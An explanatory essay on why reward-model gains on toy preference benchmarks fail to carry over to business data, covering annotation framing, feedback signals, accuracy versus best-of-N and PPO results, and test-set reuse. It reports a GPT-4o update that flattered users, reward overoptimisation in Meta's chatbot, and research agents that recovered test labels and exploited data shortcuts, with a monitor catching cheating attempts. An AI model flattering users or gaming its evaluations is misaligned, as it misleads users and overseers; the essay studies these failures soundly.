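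Zhou and Li warn that their data are synthetic, so the text may share patterns typical of language models and lack the variety of human writing. They checked a fifth of the cases by hand, but they do not know whether the reward models would rank in the same order on prompts and responses written by people. *RMGAP* also covers only style, so it does not test whether a reward model can apply a refund policy. It does show that a reward model can score high on a general benchmark and still make many errors, even when the prompt makes the preference clear.

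### How the question changes the answer

Companies also influence preferences through the way they ask for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), using a simple computer game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Every participant learned that a move takes away one point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. A person can judge a route by the points it collects (its partial return) or by how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones (its regret), and the two approaches sometimes favour different routes.

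In the first experiment, the researchers showed participants either the partial return or the regret next to each route. They never told participants to use the number, but participants' choices moved significantly towards whichever measure they saw. Training people to calculate one of the measures had a similar effect. When the trained participants then played a new game, only those trained on partial return still showed a significant shift.

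Changing the question had a smaller effect. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a third wording significantly moved people towards a measure the researchers had not intended. Each wording had only nine or ten participants, and judging routes in a game is very different from judging replies to customers. Still, choices changed while the scoring rules stayed the same, so a difference between two sets of labels does not prove that the judges had different goals.

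Preference labels for language models depend heavily on how annotators interpret words such as "helpful". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that one annotator may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each may give the same answer every time, so consistency checks will not reveal the difference. In the cancelled-flight example, an annotator who values emotional support would choose the warm Reply A, even though Reply B states the refund terms.

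Other annotators may have no firm preference and form one only when asked. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from public data, the majority judgment of harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* reports an experiment in which annotators didn't notice that researchers had swapped their recorded preferences.

Even a stable preference may hold only for one interface. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, people compared the same pairs of ad placements with and without a label on the ads. The researchers repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and compared the results. Reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it, so each version of the interface produces a reproducible overall preference, but the two preferences may differ.

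Outsiders can rarely check whether a company asked its annotators the question it needed answered. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for how developers choose annotators, word instructions and combine judgements. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and found that current disclosure does not let outsiders meaningfully evaluate whether deployed systems reflect diverse values.

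### What ratings, clicks and other behaviour measure

A company might avoid these problems by learning from behaviour instead of asking annotators. But data on each kind of behaviour can only be used to answer a narrow question, and it omits some people.

| Signal | What it records | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How a user felt about one reply at that moment | Users who rate nothing, and anything a user learns later |
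| Click | That a title or preview attracted someone | People who never saw the option or did not need to click |
| Edit | What an agent changed before sending | Errors the agent missed or had no time to fix, and the reason for each change |
| Adoption | That an agent used a suggestion | The customer's opinion, and good suggestions that the agent had no occasion to use |
| Resolved case | That the company closed the case | Customers who gave up or complained elsewhere |

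In the cancelled-flight example, Reply A might score well on most of these signals. The traveller reads the promise of a full refund, gives the reply a thumbs-up and leaves, and the company closes the case. When only half the money arrives a week later, the traveller opens a new case, and nothing connects the complaint to the original rating.

Missing feedback can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one style of reply satisfies 60 of every 100 customers and another satisfies 70. The first style is warmer, so 10% of its satisfied customers leave a thumbs-up, compared with 5% for the second. The first style then receives 6 thumbs-up per 100 customers and the second receives 3.5, so a reward model that predicts thumbs-up will score the first style higher even though it satisfies fewer people. On Meta's chatbot, where about one response in a thousand receives a heart, small differences in who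 reacts could matter a great deal.

Labels from employees avoid some of these gaps but don't include customers' judgments. In his lecture on preference data, Lambert lists as open questions whether workplace labels transfer to end users and whether paid judges differ from volunteers.

### ChatGPT's sycophancy update

A company can predict its users' feedback correctly and still train its model towards the wrong goal. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

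OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this addition, combined with other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

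Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on predicted ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.7. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply wins by 0.70 to 0.54. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.60 to 0.55. Training then favors the flattering reply, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. In a live test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users and launched it. OpenAI's live tests rely on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one had the same weakness as the new training signal. Both measured how much people liked the model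 at the time. In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This is direct evidence from a live product. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the ratings may have caused most of the problem or only part of it.

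People also do not always reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three public datasets validated the user. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less validating. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. These results do not contradict OpenAI's account, because they come from comparisons of general chat responses rather than ratings of single ones. A weak preference can also have a large effect once reinforcement learning optimises for it.

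### What different settings have in common

Some preferences hold across settings, which limits how much this explanation can account for. In the same study, when the user had made a correct factual claim, preferred responses were more validating in all three datasets, by between 4.1 and 14.5 points. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, preferred responses were more validating by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but less validating by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's voters choose what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the contrast does not measure preference shift alone.

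*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares what annotators favoured in three sets of general chat preferences and finds that most traits mattered to a similar degree in each. Longer responses did better in all three. Politeness was an exception: it had a clear positive effect in two datasets but almost none in the votes from a chatbot arena. These similarities should help a reward model transfer between public datasets, but companies may not share all of the same preferences, as with the insurer's sales staff, who would always reject the longer reply.

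A rubric, or written list of criteria, can help by making a company's requirements explicit. RedNote, whose live search test was a modest success, used one in its annotation process. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, annotators see the user's query and the retrieved notes, score each response separately for factual grounding, safety and format, and then choose between the responses. A false promise of a refund would therefore get a low grounding score even if the annotator liked the reply overall. No published comparison isolates how much this procedure contributed to RedNote's result.

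The best evidence that stated criteria recover lost accuracy comes from public benchmarks. When Pitis and colleagues wrote a context for each part of the original RewardBench, their trained reward model's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.1%, and on a smaller set of human preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, from 88.7% to 91.9%. These gains are useful but far smaller than those on the synthetic pairs, probably because most of the benchmark pairs had a clear winner without any context.

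Rubrics and context can themselves encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising them made the model wrongly agree with users 2.95 percentage points more often than suppressing them did. With randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions, so the wording of a rubric matters more than whether a team has one. In a separate test of 14 chatbots, placing a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. That test measured the chatbots' own answers, but a reward model that sees customer profiles could learn to reward the same behaviour.

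The difference between what businesses want and what the toy task measures only partly explains why Anthropic's production attempt failed. Company rules that the pretrained model could not infer would explain the weak margins. But the coherence search had earlier matched human labels on other production pairs, so for those pairs at least, the model could already infer much of what the company wanted.

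## Fourth explanation: accuracy on pairs does not measure usefulness

A reward model can be as accurate on business data as on toy data and still not improve the product. Suppose the booking company's old reward model agreed with its support agents on 65% of new pairs, and its replacement agrees on 75%. The company uses the new model to pick the best of 16 drafts for each customer, but customers are no happier. Accuracy measures how well the model ranks pairs of replies collected earlier. In use, the system sends the highest-scoring draft, and reinforcement learning also trains the policy model to write more drafts like it. Both steps favour responses that were rare or absent in the test, which the reward model may misjudge.

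This explanation concerns teams whose accuracy improved, so it cannot explain the two business cases where methods failed most clearly. OpenAI measured only accuracy on the ChatGPT comparisons, and Anthropic's method stalled because weak margins corrected few labels.

### What accuracy predicts in the simplest case

Suppose the true rewards of a policy model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and the reward model's score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the true reward. For two responses chosen at random, the chance that the reward model ranks them correctly is

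$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(\rho)}{\pi}$$

If the system samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected true reward exceeds the policy model's average by

$$\text{gain} = \rho \cdot m_N$$

The gain is measured in standard deviations, and m_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for N = 16. An accuracy of 65% implies a ρ of about 0.45 and a gain of 0.80, while an accuracy of 75% implies a ρ of about 0.71 and a gain of 1.25. Raising accuracy from 65% to 75% therefore increases the gain by more than half.

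*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) starts from the same assumptions but calculates the accuracy numerically. With this kind of noise, selecting harder for high scores never lowers the true reward on average. Each extra point of score adds an average of ρ² points of true reward, or half a point at 75% accuracy and a fifth of a point at 65%. The scores overstate the improvement, but the more accurate model always does better.

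### Pairs written by different models

The formula holds only if the test pairs come from the same pool of responses the system will choose from. Many public pairs contain responses from two different models, but best-of-N compares responses from one policy model.

Suppose one model's answers are on average one standard deviation better than another's. A reward model that recognises only the better model's style, and always prefers it, is right on 76% of pairs with one answer from each model. When it chooses among 16 responses from a single model, style doesn't distinguish them, so its expected gain is zero. In the simplest case, nearly the same accuracy gave a gain of 1.25.

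Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models on pairs in which one model wrote both responses. They sampled 32 responses to each of a set of problems with checkable answers, then paired correct responses with incorrect ones. On programming problems, nine reward models that had done well on RewardBench picked the correct program in 44% to 74% of pairs, and three of them scored 52% or less. Programs also differ from chat responses in other ways, so having one model write both responses may explain only part of these low scores.

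### Rare mistakes that selection finds

The simple relation also fails under best-of-N when a reward model's worst errors are among the responses it scores highest. Suppose the reward model with 75% accuracy has one added flaw. In the cancelled-flight example, it scores drafts that promise a full refund above all others, although their true reward is two standard deviations below average. These drafts make up 2% of the total, so about 4% of random pairs contain one. The model gets nearly all of those pairs wrong, which lowers its accuracy to 72%. A test on 500 pairs could easily miss this drop.

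The effect on best-of-N is much larger. The table shows the expected true gain in standard deviations.

| Drafts sampled | Chance that at least one makes the false promise | 72% accuracy, with the flaw | 75% accuracy, no flaw | 65% accuracy, no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 73% | −1.00 | 1.66 | 1.06 |

With 16 drafts, the flawed model does worse than one whose accuracy is seven points lower. With 64, the company would do better sending a random draft. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the policy model learns to make the false promise in more than 2% of its drafts.

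In reward overoptimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. Frick and colleagues saw this on the programming problems, where for many reward models the chosen program became less likely to be correct as the number of candidates grew. The closest example from a business is Meta's chatbot, which began to repeat loving goodbyes when the company optimised heavily for predicted heart reactions.

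How often such flaws occur has to be measured separately from accuracy. In one part of their simulation, Wen, Lou and colleagues compared how reward models of similar accuracy performed as selection became stronger. Quality hardly declined when judged by one version of the true reward, but it fell noticeably with nearly every reward model when judged by another.

### How well accuracy predicts best-of-N

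Nobody can observe people's true reward directly, so Wen, Lou and colleagues simulated it. They trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each model in turn supplied the "true" reward while the other nine served as imperfect reward models, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured the imperfect model's accuracy on RewardBench and the share of the possible improvement that a policy model achieved with it:

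$$\text{share achieved} = \frac{J(\text{optimised for the imperfect reward}) - J(\text{start})}{J(\text{optimised for the true reward}) - J(\text{start})}$$

J is the average true reward of a policy model's responses. If J starts at 2.0, reaches 2.6 with the imperfect reward and would have reached 3.0 with the true reward, the share of the possible improvement achieved is 0.6.

Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-N, but reward models of similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The researchers also ranked the results and averaged the reciprocal rank of the most accurate reward model. The average was 0.63. It would have been 1 if the most accurate model had always given the best result, and 0.5 if it had always come second.

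Malik and colleagues found a stronger relation on public tasks, using their benchmark RewardBench 2 (titled *RewardEval* at ICLR 2026). They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to problems in maths, coding, factual knowledge and other subjects. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on these tasks.

This may be too optimistic for a product with a strong policy model. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak policy model to write the responses, because stronger models got so many problems right that the choice between 16 responses mattered less. With stronger models, a reward model's success on one task no longer predicted its success on another.

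Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the test prompts resembled those the reward model was used on. In the simulation, accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths prompts, while the correlation for accuracy on the other four categories was at most 0.34. In Malik and colleagues' data, accuracy on the maths part of the benchmark predicted results on maths and coding tasks especially well.

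The simulation gives less support to the idea that test responses must come from the policy model. Wen, Lou and colleagues built a test from the policy model's responses. Accuracy on it had a rank correlation of 0.64 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.75 for the original RewardBench responses, which came from various models. However, their ten reward models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they had trained on, so the experiment provides little evidence about a reward model that has learned to recognise who wrote a response.

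### Reinforcement learning is harder to predict

The same simulation also used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and the share achieved fell to 0.64. Matching the category of prompts no longer helped. Accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.15 with results on maths prompts, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt affects responses to others.

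The most informative test pairs also changed, from a middling response against a poor one for best-of-N to a very good response against a middling one for PPO. This fits the mechanism, since PPO moves the policy model further and the reward model soon has to compare responses that would all count as good in the original test.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on the same policy model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine public tasks before PPO. The table shows five of the reward models. The best-of-16 and PPO figures come from different sets of tasks, so they can be compared only within a column.

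| Reward model started from | RewardBench 2 score | Result with best-of-16 | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| The policy model | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| The policy model | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| The policy model | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| The policy model, with flipped training labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model in the first row had the highest benchmark score and the best result with best-of-16, but PPO with it barely improved the policy model. The reward model in the fourth row scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, yet PPO with it improved the policy model by six points.

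Across all 17 runs, benchmark scores and PPO results have a correlation of 0.72. The correlation falls to −0.72 without the three weakest reward models, which are so poor that no team would consider using them. For the remaining 14 reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results is still positive, at 0.66.

The reversal comes from five reward models that did not match the policy model. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two had trained only on data whose prompts differed from those in PPO. The policy model reached between 54.5 and 58.5 with these five, and between 59.5 and 60.7 with the nine matched reward models that had decent scores. The mismatch does not have to be large, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy model share a base model. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the Llama-based reward models with a weaker penalty for moving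 away from the starting model and found the same gap. They also found that the mismatched reward models scored well on other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, so the problem is not limited to their own benchmark.

Malik and colleagues didn't establish why the mismatch is so harmful. In their other experiments, reward models gave slightly higher scores to text from the model they started from, which might contribute. Their procedure may also make PPO look safer than it is. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several training runs, judged by performance on the tasks themselves, so the results would not show any later decline in quality from overoptimisation.

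This limits how useful a public ranking is to a company. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own policy model instead of downloading the top-scoring reward model.

### Which measures predict what people prefer

Benchmark tasks with right answers are a narrow test of usefulness. Frick and colleagues instead asked Chatbot Arena users to judge assistants trained with different reward models. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine reward models, they built a training set by marking the response it scored highest as preferred and another of the 16, drawn at random, as rejected. They trained one copy of the Llama model on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and released the nine assistants anonymously for six days. These assistants and three unmodified models collected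 12,190 votes in total.

Whether training helped depended on the choice of reward model. The model had a rating of 1178 before training. The best of the nine trained assistants reached 1216, but four ended between 1172 and 1176, no better than before. On the usual scale for such ratings, the gap between the best and the worst means that people preferred the best to the worst in about 56% of comparisons.

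Frick and colleagues found that plain pairwise accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes predicted these ratings better than any other measure they tried, including accuracy on problems with right answers. The overall correlation was 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

How closely a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matched the voters' ranking had almost no relation to the outcome. Errors on single prompts cancel out in such a ranking, but not in training, because training uses one comparison at a time.

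A reward model's performance on its weaker prompt categories predicted the ratings better than its average performance did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy model can exploit a weakness in any category during training. A company could therefore check accuracy separately for refunds, complaints and technical questions.

These correlations rest on only nine reward models, so an observed correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures before identifying the best ones. The two top assistants both used Athene reward models, which some of the same researchers had helped to develop. The votes were blind, so their involvement did not bias the ratings, but two closely related models can account for much of a correlation among nine. The exceptions are also large. In Liu and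 colleagues' scores on the same human preferences, InternLM2 20B is more accurate than OffsetBias, but its assistant was rated 27 points lower.

The setting also favoured accuracy. The test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so it gives the policy model less opportunity than PPO does to find new weaknesses in the reward model. Frick and colleagues limit their conclusions to this base model and training algorithm.

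Two studies test alternatives to accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no damage in reinforcement learning and a few even help. Its alternative, which weights errors by the harm they do to training, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On HelpSteer3, accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with performance after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.95 for a measure that also took the reasons into account.

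### Twenty points of accuracy and the same output

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking gap between accuracy and results. It introduces a dataset called Pref-LaMP, built from the abstracts and titles of academic papers. The prompt is a paper's abstract, the preferred response is the paper's real title, and the rejected response is another researcher's title for a similar paper. Because the real title is known, the researchers could compare generated titles with it directly.

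The reward models guided a language model as it generated titles. At each step, the system took the most likely next tokens, added the reward model's score for each to the language model's score, and kept the token with the highest total. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter policy model. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
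|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg (personalised) | 67.3% | 45.9 |
| LoRE (personalised) | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Standard reward model, score averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| No reward model, retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Three reward models with accuracies up to almost 20 points apart produced practically the same titles. Rezk and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a broken way to choose reward models for this purpose. But all three gained only half a point over using no reward model, so the guidance may have been too weak to change the titles much. In that case, even a perfect reward model might have made little difference. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from the version that averaged its score over tokens, which made the titles clearly worse despite an accuracy of 84.7%.

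The test pairs may also have been easy because a reward model can often reject another paper's title for not fitting the abstract. All the titles that a language model writes for that abstract will fit it reasonably well, so the skill that produced the 85% accuracy is of little use in choosing between them. The reward models also had to score unfinished titles, whereas the accuracy test used complete ones.

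Rezk and colleagues also show how a team could miss the problem. The standard reward model scored titles generated with its guidance higher than unguided ones 99.9% of the time. A team that relied on this figure would have reported a very large improvement.

The practical lesson of Pref-LaMP applies only to similar uses. Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-N because they considered it too slow for personalised text, and they did not train the policy model with reinforcement learning. Word overlap is also a crude measure of quality, since a good title may share few words with the original.

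### Why the studies disagree

None of these studies used business data. The correlations below are standard (Pearson) correlations except for the last one.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models compared | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues (simulation) | Best-of-N | Ten, with different shares of flipped labels | 0.75 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues (simulation) | PPO | The same ten | 0.64 |
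| Malik and colleagues (public tasks) | Best-of-16 | 113, from very poor to leading | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues (public tasks) | PPO | 14 with decent scores | −0.72 |
| Frick and colleagues (general chat) | DPO | Nine strong models | 0.77 |
| *R-Align* (HelpSteer3) | Reinforcement learning | Accuracies of 73% to 76% | 0.37 |
| Rezk and colleagues (paper titles) | Guidance token by token | Accuracies of 44% to 85% | −0.11 (Kendall rank correlation) |

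Part of the spread comes from how the reward model is used. Best-of-N only selects among responses that the policy model already writes, so a test on similar responses remains relevant. PPO creates new responses, and token-by-token guidance requires judgements that the test doesn't cover. Results also depend on the policy model, as the five mismatched reward models show, and on how success is measured. InternLM2 7B picked the correct program in only 44% of Frick and colleagues' programming pairs, but voters ranked its assistant third of the nine.

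The range of accuracy among the reward models in a study may matter as much as any of these. A study that includes both a model with 90% accuracy and one close to guessing will find a high correlation between accuracy and usefulness, because the first model is predictably more useful. But in the simplest case described earlier, an increase from 73% to 76% adds only 0.12 standard deviations to the gain from best-of-16. Differences in tail errors or in the match with the policy model can easily outweigh that.

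Companies usually work within this narrow range. A team that tests a new training method on a toy task hopes to raise accuracy by a few points from an already decent level. Even if the full gain carries over to its business data, the studies give little reason to expect a visible improvement in the product, particularly after reinforcement learning. A best-of-N trial on a pilot set would be more informative because it uses the company's own policy model.

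Meta's check on earlier versions of its own chatbot suggests that testing a reward model in conditions closer to its use can work in a real product. But those versions had not been trained on the new reward, so the check could not reveal the farewells that appeared once Meta optimised for that reward.

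## Fifth explanation: the first result was inflated or the method was poorly carried over

A result can also disappear because of what the researchers did, whatever the business data are like. The gain on the toy task may have been partly luck, because a team that tries many variants on one test and reports the best score tends to pick a lucky one. Or the method may be sound, but the team ran it on the business data with the wrong model, prompt or settings. In that case the method is worth trying again, but if the first result was inflated, there was less of a gain to reproduce than the team believes.

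### How choosing the best variant inflates its score

Suppose a team tests reward models on 1,000 preference pairs, and each model has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of a measured accuracy is about 1.4 points. If the team tries N equally good variants with independent errors and keeps the highest score, that score exceeds the true accuracy by an average of

$$\text{excess} = m_N \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

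Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of pairs, and m_N is again the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 variants, m_N is about 2.51, so the winner looks 3.6 points better than it is. Those 3.6 points will disappear on business data, even if that data is as clean as the toy data.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all the variants judge the same pairs. A mislabelled pair counts against every good variant alike. If two equally accurate variants typically choose differently on a share d of the pairs, the excess becomes

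$$\text{excess} = m_N \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

Independent variants with 70% accuracy would disagree on 42% of the pairs, which gives the same 3.6 points. Variants that differ only in one setting or a random seed disagree less often. The table shows the average excess in percentage points on 1,000 pairs.

| Variants tried | Independent errors | Different choices on 20% of pairs | Different choices on 5% of pairs |
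|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this similarity as a reason heavily used benchmarks often stay informative. Having many possible answers per question also helps, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Preference pairs have only two possible answers, so this protects them least.

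Choosing the best random seed inflates a score in the same way. If Le and colleagues had reported the best of their three training runs instead of the average, each figure would have risen by about 0.85 times the standard deviation between runs.

### What happens when researchers reuse a test

Measured inflation is often smaller than the worst case. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on image and text classification. In each run they trained 30 models with random settings and seeds, then picked one by validation score and one by test score. Picking by test score raised that score by up to 0.2 points on a set of 60,000 images, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a text task with about 4,000 examples. In nearly half of the image runs, both methods picked the same model.

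The ranking of model designs barely changed either, but every design had received the same treatment. If a team tunes its method on the test but doesn't tune the baseline on it, the method has an unfair advantage. Fregonara and colleagues also caution that random search is a mild form of test reuse, because researchers normally use each score to decide what to try next.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested that behaviour with AI research agents on eight tasks, including training a small reward model on HH-RLHF. The agents saw only validation scores and ran up to several hundred experiments per task. On all eight tasks, results on held-out data closely followed the validation scores. The researchers then condensed the agents' methods into 32-token descriptions and gave them to new agents that had no access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases,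 the new agents came within 5% of the original performance or exceeded it.

The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. New agents working from a 128-token description failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, but they also failed on six of the other 64. A gain that can be reproduced only with the original code and test set is therefore suspicious.

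Reusing a test set is riskier when developers see several scores instead of one. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that the number of test examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root when there are enough criteria. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions then requires about ten times as many examples rather than twice as many. They also simulated a deliberate attack on four language-model benchmarks. The attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials with feedback on separate tasks, compared with 49% with feedback on the overall score alone. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. Still, a company that tracks refunds, complaints and technical questions separately has more chances to choose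 a model that scored well by luck.

### Unlimited scoring in Anthropic's automated study

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited scoring, "essentially our test set is a validation set". In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation, and repeated the process, so lucky gains could accumulate from round to round. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. They also recovered some of the test labels, which can raise a score without improving the method.

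Other tricks relied on patterns in the data. On the maths task, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, the researchers had sampled solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal which solutions were correct. But the agents grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and found out which groups contained more correct ones. Such tricks need neither the weak teacher nor the strong model's abilities. The researchers therefore ran the main search on chat pairs, which they considered harder to exploit, and used maths and coding only to check the finished methods.

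Some of these tricks also passed the out-of-distribution test, which used problems from a different competition for maths and harder problems for coding. The questions changed, but the researchers had presumably produced the candidate solutions in much the same way, so the most frequent answer could still be right and the same models could still write better code. An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut depends on. On the chat task, the out-of-distribution pairs also could not serve as an independent check on selection, because the score the agents were trying to raise already included them.

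Luck alone probably does not explain the study's main result. If the gap between teacher and ceiling were 10 points, raising the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 0.23 to 0.97 would take 7.4 points of accuracy. That is twice the gain expected by chance from picking the best of 100 independent variants on 1,000 pairs. The best method also worked on maths and coding. But the agents spent far more time on the task than the researchers spent tuning the human baseline, so part of the difference may come from effort rather than better ideas. In a later study of alignment failures such as deception, Anthropic used another model to monitor its research agents and found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts.

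### What a fresh test set repairs

A fresh test set contains pairs that played no part in choosing the variant, so the winner's score on it is correct on average, although with 1,000 pairs the score still has a standard error of 1.4 points. When Fregonara and colleagues tested their selected image models on 2,000 new images, the advantage of selecting on the original test set could no longer be distinguished from noise. A fresh set works properly only once, because a team that changes its method after seeing the result is selecting on the new set too. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and using each as a validation set after its first use.

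New pairs from the same source don't fix other problems. They contain the same patterns as the old pairs, so a method that exploits who wrote each response will still do well. If the team discarded a better variant because of an unlucky score, or tuned the baseline badly, new pairs won't correct that. They also don't show whether the company's customers have the same preferences.

A fresh set also does not remove contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on test data or on text very close to it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adding three copies of six reasoning benchmarks to a model's training data raised its average score by 10.8 points. The effect on preference benchmarks may differ, but *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes that many of them, including RewardBench and RM-Bench, raise the same concern.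 New benchmarks are safer only for a while, because their contents can enter later training data, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* therefore excludes benchmarks published more than a month before its base model.

Contamination could produce the gap between toy and business results, because a public model may have seen public preference pairs in training but not a company's private ones. Lambert describes benchmark scores that rose even when researchers trained models on random rewards, which should happen only with contamination. He says this confounded many early experiments with Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. The strong model in Anthropic's automated study was a Qwen 3 base model, so memorisation might have strengthened its preferences on public pairs. This is conjecture, and Wen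 and colleagues say they made sure that a model could not solve their tasks from memorised data alone.

### Methods that depend on model size

A method can also fail because it needs abilities that the new model lacks. Wen and colleagues report that approaches using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. Conversely, they expect that methods relying on a strong model's untrained judgement may stop working on a small model.

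Whether a larger preference model does better depends on the kind of test. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million preference pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, models of every size improved steadily with more data. On tests with right answers, such as maths and coding, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones. Neither size nor data brought a clear improvement on tests of subjective preferences, perhaps because these tests partly reward style and the models became more neutral about style as they grew. A team that finds a larger model better at a task with right answers therefore cannot assume it will also be better at predicting customers' preferences.

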